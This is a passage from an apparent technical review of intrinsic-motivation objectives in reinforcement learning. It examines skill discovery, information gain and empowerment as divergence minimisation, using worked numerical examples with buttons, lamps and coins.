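For skill discovery, the agent first draws a skill $z_k$ and then follows it for a number of steps. Writing $z_{k(t)}$ for the skill in force at step $t$, the actual distribution is

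$$p(x,a,z)=\prod_k p(z_k)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid x_{\le t},a_{<t},z_{k(t)})\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a_{<t}).$$

The target has a predictor that guesses the skills from the inputs, and a prior over actions:

$$\tau(x,a,z)\propto\prod_k\tau(z_k\mid x)\prod_t\tau(a_t).$$

Expanding the divergence gives three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(x\mid a)\,\|\,\tau(x)]}_{\text{control}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi(a\mid x,z)\,\|\,\tau(a)]}_{\text{action cost}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\log\tau(z\mid x)-\log p(z)]}_{\text{skill information}}.$$

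The skill information rewards skills that an observer could tell apart by watching the inputs. The action cost favours acting as randomly as possible within each skill. The control term is the same as for empowerment.

How much of this was in the original methods? Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, provide a convenient template:

$$\mathrm{E}[\log q(z\mid\text{trajectory})]+\beta\sum_t \mathrm{E}\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t,z)).$$

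As run in Gregor and colleagues' experiments, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) fits this form with $\beta=0$ and a predictor that uses only the final state. DIAYN, from *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), has a positive $\beta$ and predicts the skill from each state separately. VALOR, Achiam and colleagues' own method, also has a positive $\beta$ but decodes the skill from the whole trajectory, using the changes between eleven evenly spaced observations. It hides the actions from the decoder because the agent could otherwise signal its skill through them and ignore the environment.

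The entropy term in the template is the action cost with a uniform prior. APD therefore adds an action cost to VIC, but DIAYN and VALOR already had one. Only the control term is new to all three methods.

Eysenbach and colleagues included it because two skills can be perfectly distinguishable and still almost the same. In a corridor of 100 cells, two skills that end in cells 50 and 51 carry 1 bit of information, the same as two that end at opposite walls. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) reports that agents trained on mutual information alone often learn such static skills, since the objective gives them no incentive to explore further. If random actions spread each skill's end point evenly over three neighbouring cells, skills centred on cells 50 and 51 share two cells, and the information drops to a third of a bit. The centres must be at least three cells apart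 to recover the full bit. In a grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best solution divides the states evenly between the skills, with each skill spending equal time in every state of its share.

With $\beta=1$, VALOR's objective is an exact joint divergence if the target above includes the environment's dynamics as an extra factor, as in maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The control term then cancels, and the target's preferred inputs become those an agent acting at random would see. Achiam and colleagues had found the same relation by another route, showing that their entropy term corresponds to a divergence from the trajectories of a uniformly random policy. Even without the extra factor, the control term with uniform preferences is constant if the environment adds the same amount of noise everywhere, or none. The two targets therefore lead to the same behaviour in a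 deterministic simulator.

DIAYN is further from an exact match, because it rewards recognition at every step. With four equally likely skills, a perfectly recognisable skill contributes 2 bits to the divergence, however long it lasts. In DIAYN, leaving discounting aside, it earns 2 bits at each step, or 400 bits over an episode of 200 steps. Eysenbach and colleagues also multiply the action entropy by 0.1, a value they chose by experiment. Relative to action entropy, recognisability therefore has up to 2,000 times as much weight in DIAYN as in the divergence. Deriving the objective from a single divergence does fix the weights, but they differ from the ones that made DIAYN work.

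The methods also differ in how they set the skill distribution $p(z)$. Gregor and colleagues let the agent learn it, which brings the objective close to a channel capacity. Eysenbach and colleagues keep it uniform because they found that a learned distribution soon concentrates on a few skills, which then receive all the training. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, observed the same collapse with 20 skills in three simulated environments. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) objects that a fixed distribution abandons the original purpose of the skills, since it cannot depend on where the agent is. In APD, $p(z)$ is part of the actual distribution, and the designer may fix it or leave it adjustable, so the derivation fits both methods and cannot show which is better.

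APD's predictor uses all the inputs, and Hafner and colleagues recover ordinary skill discovery by restricting it to the inputs during the skill. The wider version, which they present as a generalisation, is not necessarily an improvement. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) studies which skills help an agent that later has to reach a given state. If the agent must be there at a set time, the matching objective is information about the state at that time. If the goal stays in place and gives a reward on every visit, the matching objective concerns how often the agent occupies each state, with later visits discounted. Skills that follow different routes to one end state get the maximum score when the predictor uses the whole trajectory, yet they are useless for reaching any other state on time.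 Belikov makes the same objection to DIAYN and suggests adding a task reward or a curiosity bonus, or giving the skill label more structure.

### Predicting inputs from skills

The methods so far guess the skill from the inputs. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, go the other way. Their method, DADS, learns to predict the next state from the present state and the skill, and the objective is

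$$I(x';z\mid x)\ge\mathrm{E}[\log q(x'\mid x,z)-\log p(x'\mid x)].$$

*Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) sorts skill-discovery methods into reverse forms, which infer skills from states, and forward forms, which predict states from skills. These correspond to the two ways of writing APD's information bound. The forward form rewards transitions that are predictable within a skill and different between skills. An advantage of this form is that the agent can also use the predictor as a model for planning, to work out which skills to combine in sequence when given a task.

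The forward form requires $p(x'\mid x)$, which is unknown. Sharma and colleagues estimate it by averaging the learned predictor over randomly drawn skills, up to 500 when skills are continuous. They show that replacing this probability with an approximation raises the estimate of the information, so the reward is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

A year before APD, the appendix to their paper had already derived DADS and DIAYN from a KL divergence between an actual and a desired distribution. In the desired distribution for DADS, the next state depends on the present state and the skill but not directly on the action. After fitting this distribution as well as possible, they obtain a divergence of

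$$\sum_t I(a_t;\{x_t,z\})+I(x_{t+1};\{x_t,a_t\})-I(x_{t+1};\{x_t,z\}).$$

The derivation of DADS then gives each of the first two terms an adjustable weight and sets the middle term's weight to zero, on the grounds that the agent cannot change the environment's dynamics. But the middle term also depends on which states the agent visits and which actions it takes there, and the agent can change both. A strict divergence would keep the term's weight at one. Setting it to zero plays the same role in deriving DADS as cancelling the control term does in deriving VALOR.

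### Hidden states and model parameters

For information gain, the latent is something the agent never gets to see, such as the parameters $w$ of its model of the environment. Hafner and colleagues use deterministic actions here, so the actions need no symbol of their own:

$$p(x,w)=p(w)\prod_t p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad \tau(x,w)=\tau(w)\prod_t\tau(x_t\mid x_{<t},w).$$

In the actual distribution, $p(w)$ is the agent's belief and the other factor is the environment under the agent's control. The target is a model with a prior over its parameters. Separating past from future inputs gives the four terms of the general decomposition, and the exploration term becomes the information gain about $w$:

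$$\mathrm{E}[\log\tau(w\mid x)-\log p(w\mid x_<)].$$

If the latents are hidden states instead of parameters, the same terms lead the agent to learn about its current situation, for example by opening a door to see what is behind it. Hafner and colleagues give NDIGO and DVBF-LM as examples of such agents.

In the actual distribution as written, the belief $p(w)$ does not depend on future inputs, so under that distribution future inputs carry no information about $w$. This matters for the earlier agent that cannot tell whether its buttons have the separate or the paired wiring, thinks the two equally likely, and has a sensor that confuses lamps 1 and 2 one time in ten. Pressing button 2 should gain it about 0.53 bits. But if the expectation draws $w$ from the belief before the press, the term is −0.74 bits for button 2 and zero for button 1, so the agent would prefer button 1, which teaches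 it nothing. The expression is an information gain only if $w$ is drawn from the belief as updated by the new input. The methods below compute it this way, which means treating the agent's future updates as part of what actually happens.

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to the weights of a neural network that predicts the next state. After each step it computes the KL divergence of the updated belief about the weights from the old belief, multiplies it by a coefficient $\eta$, and adds it to the task reward. The network is trained separately, by ordinary variational inference on stored experience, so the method contains both of APD's past terms and its information gain. It has no control term apart from the task reward, and no reward for input entropy. It also divides each gain by a running median of earlier gains, so the bonus is no longer in bits and its size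 relative to the reward depends on tuning.

VIME pays the bonus after the agent has stumbled on something informative. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, plan for it instead. Their method, MAX, trains several models on different subsets of the agent's experience and treats them as samples from its belief. The expected information gain of an action is then the disagreement among their predictions:

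$$H\Big(\frac1N\sum_i p_i(x'\mid x,a)\Big)-\frac1N\sum_i H\big(p_i(x'\mid x,a)\big).$$

If one model predicts lamp 2 for button 2 and another predicts lamp 1, the average prediction has 1 bit of entropy and the separate predictions have none, so the gain is 1 bit. If both models predict that the button lights lamp 1 or 2 at random, the two entropies are equal and the gain is zero. The agent therefore has no incentive to seek out noise once the models have learned that it is random. For continuous states, the entropy of the average prediction has no formula, so Shyam and colleagues use a different measure, Rényi entropy, which has one.

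Plan2Explore, the agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), uses a simpler proxy for information gain, the disagreement among models that each predict the next input. With enough data, the models all converge on the mean of that input, so the bonus disappears even where the environment is random. Like MAX, Plan2Explore explores without a task reward, and both keep the information gain but omit APD's control term.

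### Why only some latents have a past term

An agent that has pressed button 2 knows that it did so, and it cannot change how much the press affected a lamp that has already lit. The information between past actions and past inputs is therefore a constant, and Hafner and colleagues drop it. They condition the remaining terms on past actions as interventions, treating them as values the agent set itself and not as evidence about hidden causes. Skills are like actions in this respect, because the agent samples the skill label and remembers it.

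The wiring, by contrast, stays hidden after the press. The agent can use the lamp it saw to improve its belief about the wiring (the past term), and it can choose its next press to learn more (the future term). Hidden states and model parameters have both terms for this reason.

Skill-discovery methods use past episodes to train a predictor that recognises the skills. APD includes the predictor's weights in the target as a single estimate. Improving this estimate tightens the information bound, but because the weights are treated as certain, exploration offers no information gain about them.

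| Latents | Target | Past terms | Future terms | Earlier methods | What differs from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Reward, environment dynamics and action prior | None | Reward, action cost | Soft actor-critic | Nothing |
| Actions | Predictor of actions from inputs | None | Control, empowerment | $k$-step empowerment | Covers all future inputs; adds the control term |
| Skills | Predictor of skills from inputs, and action prior | None | Control, action cost, skill information | VIC, DIAYN, VALOR, DADS | Adds the control term to all, and the action cost to VIC; fixes the weights |
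| Hidden states | Model of inputs given states | Simplicity, representation learning | Control, information gain | NDIGO, DVBF-LM | Trains representation and policy on one objective |
| Model parameters | Model of inputs given parameters | Simplicity, model learning | Control, information gain | VIME, MAX, Plan2Explore | Adds the control term; fixes the weights |

Only maximum entropy reinforcement learning follows unchanged from the target that Hafner and colleagues give. In the other rows, they recover the information term, but the other terms are new or weighted differently. Designers can often restore the original objective by copying a factor of the actual distribution into the target, but then they are choosing the target to fit an objective they already know.

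### New objectives

Hafner and colleagues treat several of these differences as recommendations. Their main recommendation is to pair learned representations with information gain. They criticise stochastic latent actor-critic, an agent that combines representation learning with maximum entropy control, for leaving out information gain. Policy parameters can also be latents, in which case the agent explores to find out which behaviour is best.

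The same advice applies to the skill predictor. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* describes a known fault of VIC. When a skill takes the agent to a state it has not seen before, the predictor cannot yet associate that state with the skill, so exploring reduces the agent's reward. A designer could keep a belief over the predictor's weights instead of a single estimate. The divergence would then include an information gain about those weights, which tends to be largest in unfamiliar states and would offset some of the penalty.

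Hafner and colleagues also propose adding a reward for input entropy to both empowerment and maximum entropy reinforcement learning by removing the environment's dynamics from the target. In reinforcement learning, they expect this to produce an agent whose inputs occur in proportion to $e^{r(x)}$. The box on which three buttons light lamp 1 and one lights lamp 2 is a counterexample. Without a task reward, their prediction implies that both lamps come on equally often. But the box is deterministic, so its dynamics contribute no entropy and removing them from the target changes nothing. The agent still presses all four buttons equally often and lights lamp 1 three times in four. An agent whose objective depended only on its inputs, with no cost on actions, would press the lamp 2 button half the time.

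For skills, they suggest that an agent should carry out its current skill recognisably and also head for parts of the environment where many skills will work. The agent will draw further skills later, and the objective covers those too when its information term spans the whole future. Seeking out such places would bring skill discovery closer to the original idea of empowerment as a reason to prefer some places to others.

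The procedure can also combine these objectives. For an agent with skills, hidden states and uncertain parameters, it gives all the corresponding terms in one sum, measured in the same units. Replacing KL with a different divergence would produce another family of objectives, which might be easier to optimise or might lead to better compromises when the agent cannot reach its target. Hafner and colleagues leave deriving these families and comparing them experimentally to later work.

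## Do the information terms still matter once the whole divergence is added up?

Each of these derivations puts an information term beside a control term, but the mutual information cancels when the whole divergence is added up. An agent that minimises the joint divergence responds only to that sum, so the information term does not act as a separate reward.

### How the information cancels

The control term compares the inputs that follow each latent value with the preferred inputs. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ inside the logarithm splits it in two:

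$$\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(x\mid z)\,\|\,\tau(x)] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)].$$

The information bound equals the same mutual information minus the error of the target's conditional distribution:

$$\mathrm{E}[\log\tau(z\mid x)-\log p(z)] = I(x;z) - \mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z\mid x)].$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)] = \mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)] + \mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z\mid x)],$$

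which is the chain rule again. The total depends on how far the inputs are from the preferred inputs and on how wrong the conditional is. It has no separate term for how much the latents carry about the inputs.

In the binary example the lamp is already on half the time, as the target requires, so only the 0.053 bits of error remain.

Millidge and colleagues derive both forms. They conclude from the first that minimising a joint divergence requires maximising information, and a few lines later they write the same quantity as the divergence of the inputs plus the posterior divergence. Hafner and colleagues also mention the chain-rule split but regroup the factors "to reveal the mutual information maximization". The regrouping is algebraically correct, but it can't create an incentive that the total divergence doesn't have.

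The same thing happens when the preferences fall on the latents. *Improve variational autoEncoder with auxiliary softmax multiclassifier* (2019), which is about networks that compress inputs into a latent code, gives the identity

$$\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z)] = I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}[p(z)\,\|\,\tau(z)]$$

and credits it to Hoffman and Johnson (2016), among others. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) has it as an inequality, with the left-hand side as an upper bound on the mutual information. Keeping beliefs close to the prior therefore costs information, bit for bit, and the bound on the other side of the sum pays it back.

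The mutual information also cancels when the past is separated from the future. Given the past, the future control term contains $I(x_>;z\mid x_<)$ and the exploration term subtracts it. In the earlier example with a second input, those two terms were 0.117 and 0.064 bits, and each contained 0.105 bits of mutual information. Removing it leaves 0.012 bits for the inputs and 0.041 bits for the error of the conditional, which add up to 0.053 bits, the same as the difference between the two original terms.

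The information term cancels in the full divergence, and it is needed only to offset a penalty in the other term. *Interpolating between sampling and variational inference with infinite stochastic mixtures* (2021) uses the identity to fit a mixture of simple distributions to a complicated one. The divergence of the whole mixture equals the average divergence of its components minus the mutual information between a sample and the component it came from. Each component is narrower than the mixture, so the average overstates how poor the fit is, and the information term corrects for this. In APD, the components are the distributions of inputs that follow each action or skill. Without the information term, the objective would penalise control.

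### A fixed target sets the amount of information

Suppose the target in the binary example keeps agreement at 0.8, and the agent can choose how reliably the lamp follows the switch. Both variables remain evenly split, so the control term equals the mutual information in every row. All values are in bits.

| Agreement | Control term | Information bound | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.322 | 0.322 |
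| 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.053 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.678 | 0.322 |

The bound rises by 0.02 bits for every percentage point of agreement. The control term rises more slowly than that below 0.8 and faster above it, so the agent stops at 0.8 with 0.278 bits of information, exactly the amount in the target. A lamp that follows the switch perfectly and a lamp that ignores it have the same divergence, although one carries a full bit and the other nothing. (The exact tie is a coincidence of the number 0.8.)

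The agent therefore matches the target's dependence between inputs and latents, just as it matches the preferred distribution of inputs. Hafner and colleagues make nearly the same point when they advise that inputs and latents should be strongly correlated under the target to maximise mutual information. When the input and latent agree with probability 0.99 under the target, the best agent achieves 0.919 bits of mutual information between them.

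When the target specifies perfect agreement, matching it is the same as maximising information. But any switch that ever fails then has an infinite divergence, so the objective can't rank a switch that works 99 per cent of the time above one that works 60 per cent of the time. When the target specifies less than perfect agreement, the designer has already chosen how much information the agent should have, and minimising the divergence only implements that choice.

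### Empowerment in a controllable room and a noisy one

For empowerment, the target combines uniform input preferences with a learned predictor of the action given the inputs. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms, each with eight lamps, and one lamp lights after every button press. In the first room, four buttons each light their own lamp, and the other four lamps never light. In the second, a random lamp lights whichever button the agent presses. The predictor has learned the true odds in both rooms, and the agent presses each button equally often. For comparison, a third room has eight buttons, one for each of its eight lamps.

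| Room | Empowerment | Control term | Information bound | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, four lamps | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Random lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight buttons, eight lamps | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The agent prefers the room with the random lamp, where no action has a predictable effect, to the room with four working buttons. This conflicts with Hafner and colleagues' description of the objective as encouraging the agent to influence its environment in as many ways as possible and to avoid actions with no predictable effect. If all three rooms are available, the agent is indifferent between the room where it has complete control and the room where it has none.

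Once the predictor is accurate, the divergence here is just $3-H(x)$, so only the input entropy counts. That entropy has two sources:

$$H(x)=H(x\mid a)+I(x;a).$$

The control term rewards noise, the first source, and the information term adds a reward for control, the second. Together they give a bit of noise and a bit of control equal weight. The information term narrows the gap between the first two rooms from 3 bits to 1 but can't reverse it.

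A larger weight could. If the designer multiplies the information bound by $\lambda$, the objective becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z\mid x)]-(\lambda-1)\,I(x;z),$$

and the four working buttons win when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5. The weight that the derivation fixes is $\lambda=1$, the one value at which the net reward for information is zero. Dropping the control term has a similar effect to raising the weight. VIME, MAX and Plan2Explore all do without it, apart from any task reward, so the information gain in those methods is a real incentive. The derivation adds back the term that would neutralise it.

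Skill discovery has a similar problem even without a control term. When the target includes the environment's dynamics, VALOR's objective with $\beta=1$ is an exact joint divergence, which reduces to the action cost minus the skill information. A divergence can't be negative, so the skill information can't exceed the action cost.

An agent has four skills and one press on the box with four separately wired buttons. If each skill presses its own button, the skills carry 2 bits of information, but each has 2 bits less randomness in its actions, so the total is zero. If every skill presses at random, both terms are zero. The totals are equal, so the agent has no reason to learn distinct skills. DIAYN gives action entropy a weight of 0.1, which puts the distinct skills 1.8 bits ahead and gives the agent a reason to learn them.

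### Information gain from a coin

For information gain, the latent is an unknown parameter, and the result depends on what counts as the actual distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. The agent can flip this coin or one it knows is fair. The target is the agent's own model, which gives heads a probability of one half for either coin.

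If the flip depends on the parameter under the actual distribution, one flip of the biased coin gives $1-0.469=0.531$ bits about the bias. The control term is also 0.531 bits, since each possible bias makes the flips more lopsided than the target's even split. The two terms cancel, so the total is zero. The total is also zero for the fair coin, which gives the agent no information.

If belief and input are separate factors, as in the distribution that Hafner and colleagues write down, the control term is zero and the bound is the same as it was for button 2 in the wiring example:

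$$1+\tfrac12\log_2 0.9+\tfrac12\log_2 0.1=-0.737\text{ bits}.$$

Now the biased coin has a divergence of 0.737 bits and the agent prefers the fair one.

A third possibility is to use the coin as it really is. Suppose it lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent updates its belief correctly after the flip. The conditional then has no error, but the inputs are 0.531 bits away from an even split, so the fair coin again has the lower total divergence.

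No other definition of the actual distribution would give the biased coin a lower divergence than the fair coin. The fair coin already matches the target exactly, so its divergence is zero, the lowest possible value, and an informative option can at best tie with it.

*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) scores plans with the same two terms, the expected information gain and the divergence of the inputs from the preferred ones. Its formula conditions the second term on the hidden states and parameters, so the information gain cancels when both terms use the same joint distribution. If the formula instead used the predicted inputs averaged over states and parameters, the information gain would count in full, and the biased coin would score 0.531 bits better than the fair one. The two formulas are easy to confuse because both compare expected with preferred inputs.

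### When Kenny's information term is not zero

In Kenny, the independence problem arises from the agent's approximations. Variational methods often treat all variables as independent to make the calculations tractable. If the agent treats future states and future inputs this way in its predictions, their mutual information is zero, so it can't expect any input to reduce its uncertainty about the states. Kenny therefore lets the distribution of future inputs given the state follow the model.

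That makes an information term possible. Kenny writes that minimising the divergence can be expected to increase information gain, but doesn't guarantee it. One reason is that the formula with the exact mutual information is only a lower bound on the divergence. The other is that the control term depends on the same predictions as the information term.

This second reason is much stronger than it sounds because of the cancellation. The control term depends on the same predictions and also contains the same mutual information with the opposite sign. Kenny's future divergence compares only the predicted states with the model's states, so the inputs drop out. Suppose an agent can look at a hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, through one of two windows. The clean window shows the switch's position correctly nine times in ten, and the dirty one shows it correctly half the time. Looking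 through the clean window yields 0.531 bits of information about the switch, and looking through the dirty one yields none. Neither changes the predicted states, so the divergence is the same for both.

Kenny also argues that an agent can't steer towards preferred inputs while it is unsure of its present situation, so it must seek information first. Over several steps this is often right. Suppose there is an even chance that buttons 2 and 3 are swapped, and on its second press the agent wants lamp 2 nine times in ten and lamp 3 otherwise. If it presses button 1 first, it can't do better on the second press than an even split between lamps 2 and 3, which is 0.737 bits from the target. If it presses button 2 first, it learns the wiring and can match the target exactly.

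Information helps here because it improves a later input. That improvement reduces the divergence of the inputs, so the agent needs no information term to find it. An agent that only maximised its expected reward would test the wiring for the same reason, and neither agent would test it if the knowledge had no later use.

### Can the environment or the target restore the reward?

Hafner and colleagues single out environments that are deterministic or equally noisy everywhere. For empowerment, this condition does help. Without noise, all the variety in the inputs comes from the actions, and with uniform preferences each bit of control lowers the divergence by one bit. The agent therefore correctly ranks the room with eight buttons above the room with four. The same holds if every room adds the same amount of noise.

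Other preferences weaken the result. If the target puts half its probability on lamp 1 and spreads the rest evenly, the agent with eight buttons presses button 1 half the time, and its actions carry 2.4 bits instead of 3.

Determinism does not make the divergence favor information gain. Hafner and colleagues hold that the information gain terms prevent the agent from settling for a trivial solution in deterministic environments. In the earlier example, the box's wiring is equally likely to be separate or paired. Button 1 lights lamp 1 under either wiring, so the model predicts the result perfectly and the divergence is zero. If the wiring is in fact separate, button 2 always lights lamp 2, but the model gave that a probability of one half, so pressing it gives a divergence of 1 bit even though the agent then updates its belief perfectly. The trivial solution, pressing button 1, therefore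 has the lower divergence.

Learning the target tightens the information bound, but it doesn't by itself favor high information, because the predictor can also learn that there is no dependence. In the binary example, if the target's agreement adjusts to match the lamp's, the divergence is zero whether that agreement is 0.5, 0.8 or 1. If the agent and the predictor both adjust, starting from 0.9 and 0.8, they meet somewhere in between, and the final amount of information depends on which adjusts faster.

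While the predictor is still learning, its errors can raise the divergence in the controllable room. A new predictor that gives each of the four buttons a probability of one quarter is already perfect in the noisy room. In the controllable room, where all four buttons work, its error is 2 bits, which raises the divergence from 1 bit to 3.

A predictor that never learns can reverse the preference. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.97 to button 1 whenever lamp 1 or lamp 5 lights, to button 2 for lamps 2 and 6, and so on, with 0.01 for each of the other buttons. The controllable room then has a divergence of 1.04 bits and the noisy one 2.99. But the controllable room's low divergence depends on its particular wiring, not just on how much control the agent has. If the four buttons are rewired so that none of them lights the lamp the predictor associates with it, the room's divergence rises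 to 7.64 bits, although the agent has as much control as before.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, encountered the same problem when adding a latent variable to a pretrained language model. Each value of the latent was meant to select a problem-solving strategy, such as proof by induction or by contradiction. The standard variational objective requires only that the answers keep their original distribution and that the inferred latent match the model's posterior. A model that ignores the latent fully satisfies both requirements, and the pretrained model starts close to that solution. During training, the answers moved closer to the original distribution, but the latent stopped carrying information and remained poorly aligned with the strategies.

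They fixed this by changing the objective. They divided the reconstruction term by the original model's own loss, concentrated it on the words that model had predicted poorly, and weighted the penalty on the latent separately. The new objective is no longer a plain joint divergence. The latents trained with it lined up with the reference strategies. The model could already have learned an informative latent, but the standard objective did not favor one.

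The remaining reply is that uniform preferences are artificial and that preferences should instead come from a predictive model, as in Hafner and colleagues' niche argument. The coin example already has such preferences, and they didn't help there. For the two rooms, suppose the model has two hypotheses, that a sequence of ten lamps is drawn at random from the first four lamps or from all eight. With even odds on the hypotheses, the divergence is 0.999 bits for the controllable room and 0.990 for the noisy room. With odds of nine to one on the first hypothesis, the figures are 0.15 and 3.31, and the agent chooses the controllable room. Reversing the odds swaps the figures, and the agent chooses the noisy room.

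The outcome therefore depends on the prior, which concerns what the lamps do, regardless of what causes it. Suppose the model has only the first hypothesis, which excludes the noisy room, and suppose there is another room with no working buttons, where a machine lights one of the first four lamps at random after every press. The inputs in this room have the same distribution as those of an agent pressing four working buttons at random, and a learned predictor is equally accurate in both rooms. The divergence is zero in both, though the agent has 2 bits of empowerment in the room with working buttons and none in the other.

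## Is the derived empowerment the quantity that was first defined?

A designer can keep APD's empowerment term from cancelling by giving it extra weight. The agent would then pursue empowerment, but not the kind that Klyubin and colleagues defined in 2005. They defined potential empowerment, whereas the derivation yields realised empowerment, which is the information that actions carry under the policy in use. Ji and colleagues call this "effective" empowerment, and Belikov calls it "on-policy".

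Suppose an agent stands at a junction with four exits that lead to four different places, and it always turns left. Its next input is certain, so its actions carry no information about that input and its realised empowerment is 0 bits. Its potential empowerment is still 2 bits. Belikov points out that potential empowerment depends only on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, so no policy can change it. For a single action and the next input, realised empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment.

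At a single junction, the gap closes when the agent uses all four exits equally often. Over a longer period, maximising the two quantities can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose the exits are one-way doors into cells where the agent's actions have no effect, and the agent can also wait. Waiting keeps five results within reach, or 2.32 bits, so an agent rewarded at each step for its potential empowerment waits forever. An agent rewarded for the information between its actions and its inputs over ten steps does best by almost always leaving. It can go through any of four doors at any of ten steps, or stay throughout, which makes 41 possible histories. The best policy makes them equally likely, which gives 5.36 bits, so the agent stays throughout in only one run in 41. Ji and colleagues found the same difference in a simulated robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The policy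 for potential empowerment takes the robot to the top, while the policy for realised empowerment takes it down by different routes.

Hafner and colleagues know the distinction, and they describe the two versions as keeping one's options open and using them.

### An agent that copies its inputs

Feedback causes a separate problem. Suppose an agent's inputs are fair coin flips, and it copies each flip into its next action. The inputs determine the actions, so the mutual information between future actions and future inputs grows by 1 bit per step, even though the agent cannot affect its inputs.

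APD's empowerment term counts these bits. At each step it compares two probabilities of the action taken,

$$\log\tau(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})-\log p(a_t\mid a_{<t}).$$

The predictor on the left is conditioned on all the inputs and gives the copied action a probability of 1. The probability on the right is one half, because it depends only on earlier actions, which carry no information about the next flip. The log probabilities therefore differ by 1 bit. In the full divergence, the agent gains nothing by copying because the control term also rises by 1 bit. If a designer gives the information term extra weight, the control term no longer fully cancels the gain from copying.

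The $k$-step version is less affected by copying. In Hafner and colleagues' definition, the action sequence includes the agent's reply to the last input, so copying yields 1 bit in total, however long the sequence. Ending the sequence one action earlier removes that bit in some environments but not all. If a single coin flip sets a lamp that then stays as it is, an agent that copies the lamp's first state still gets the bit, because the last state is the same.

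James Massey's directed information, from 1990, separates the two directions. Let each action $a_i$ come just before the input $x_i$. In the form that Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give, the information from actions to inputs is

$$I(a\to x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(a_{1:i};x_i\mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term asks how much the actions so far add to a prediction of the next input that already uses the earlier inputs. The information from inputs to actions is

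$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(x_{1:i-1};a_i\mid a_{1:i-1}),$$

and the two sums add up exactly to the ordinary mutual information. For $n$ steps of copying, the first sum is zero and the second is $n-1$ bits. For the agent that tosses a coin at each of three steps to decide whether to toggle a lamp, the first sum is 3 bits and the second is zero. APD's term is the total of both, so it gives the same score to an agent that controls its inputs and to one whose inputs control it.

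### Does treating actions as interventions help?

Hafner and colleagues tell the designer to treat actions as interventions, but only actions the agent has already taken. Future actions remain ordinary random variables that may depend on future inputs. The instruction therefore doesn't solve the problem, because at every moment the copying agent still expects one bit from each future flip.

A small change to the derivation does. The actual distribution already contains the policy $\pi(a_t\mid x_{\le t},a_{<t})$ as a factor. If the designer leaves that factor whole and compares the predictor with it, the information term becomes

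$$\sum_t\mathrm{E}\big[\log\tau(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid x_{\le t},a_{<t})\big]\;\le\; I(a\to x),$$

where the directed information now relates each input to the actions before it. The copying agent's policy gives the copied action a probability of 1, as the predictor does, and the term is zero. The environment's own factor, $p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a_{<t})$, then goes into the control term. A product of such step-by-step probabilities is what *Capacity of Finite State Channels with Feedback* (2022) defines as a causally conditioned distribution. The joint divergence keeps its value under this regrouping, and the directed information cancels from it just as the mutual information did.

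Some practical methods already work this way. Belikov's reward compares the action's probability, as estimated from the states before and after it, with the probability the policy gave it in the state before. Belikov shows why leaving out the earlier state would be a mistake, using an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions are strongly correlated with the room it is in, but it has almost no influence on what follows.

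Even so, directed information is a poor measure of how much a particular policy controls. A thermostat switches a heater by a fixed rule, and the heater warms the room. But the past temperatures determine every switch, so the switches add nothing to a prediction that already uses those temperatures, and the directed information is zero. It is zero for every deterministic policy, because directed information counts only the variety that the agent itself introduces. Measuring how much the thermostat's switch could do requires maximising over policies again.

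Philippe Capdepuy took that step in a 2011 doctoral thesis, and *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) also used directed information to extend empowerment to policies with feedback. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) define empowerment as the largest directed information that any history-dependent policy can achieve. This quantity is at least as large as the original measure, and at most $T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits for $T$ steps and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. They stress that the maximising policy is used only to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do.

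Allowing feedback can make a large difference. Suppose two buttons each light one of two lamps, and a coin flip decides whether the buttons are swapped. A sign shows the result before the agent presses a button, then goes dark. If the agent must choose its button in advance, the choice carries no information about which lamp lights, and the original measure gives 0 bits. An agent that reads the sign first can choose which lamp lights, which is 1 bit of control.

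### A version that includes hidden states

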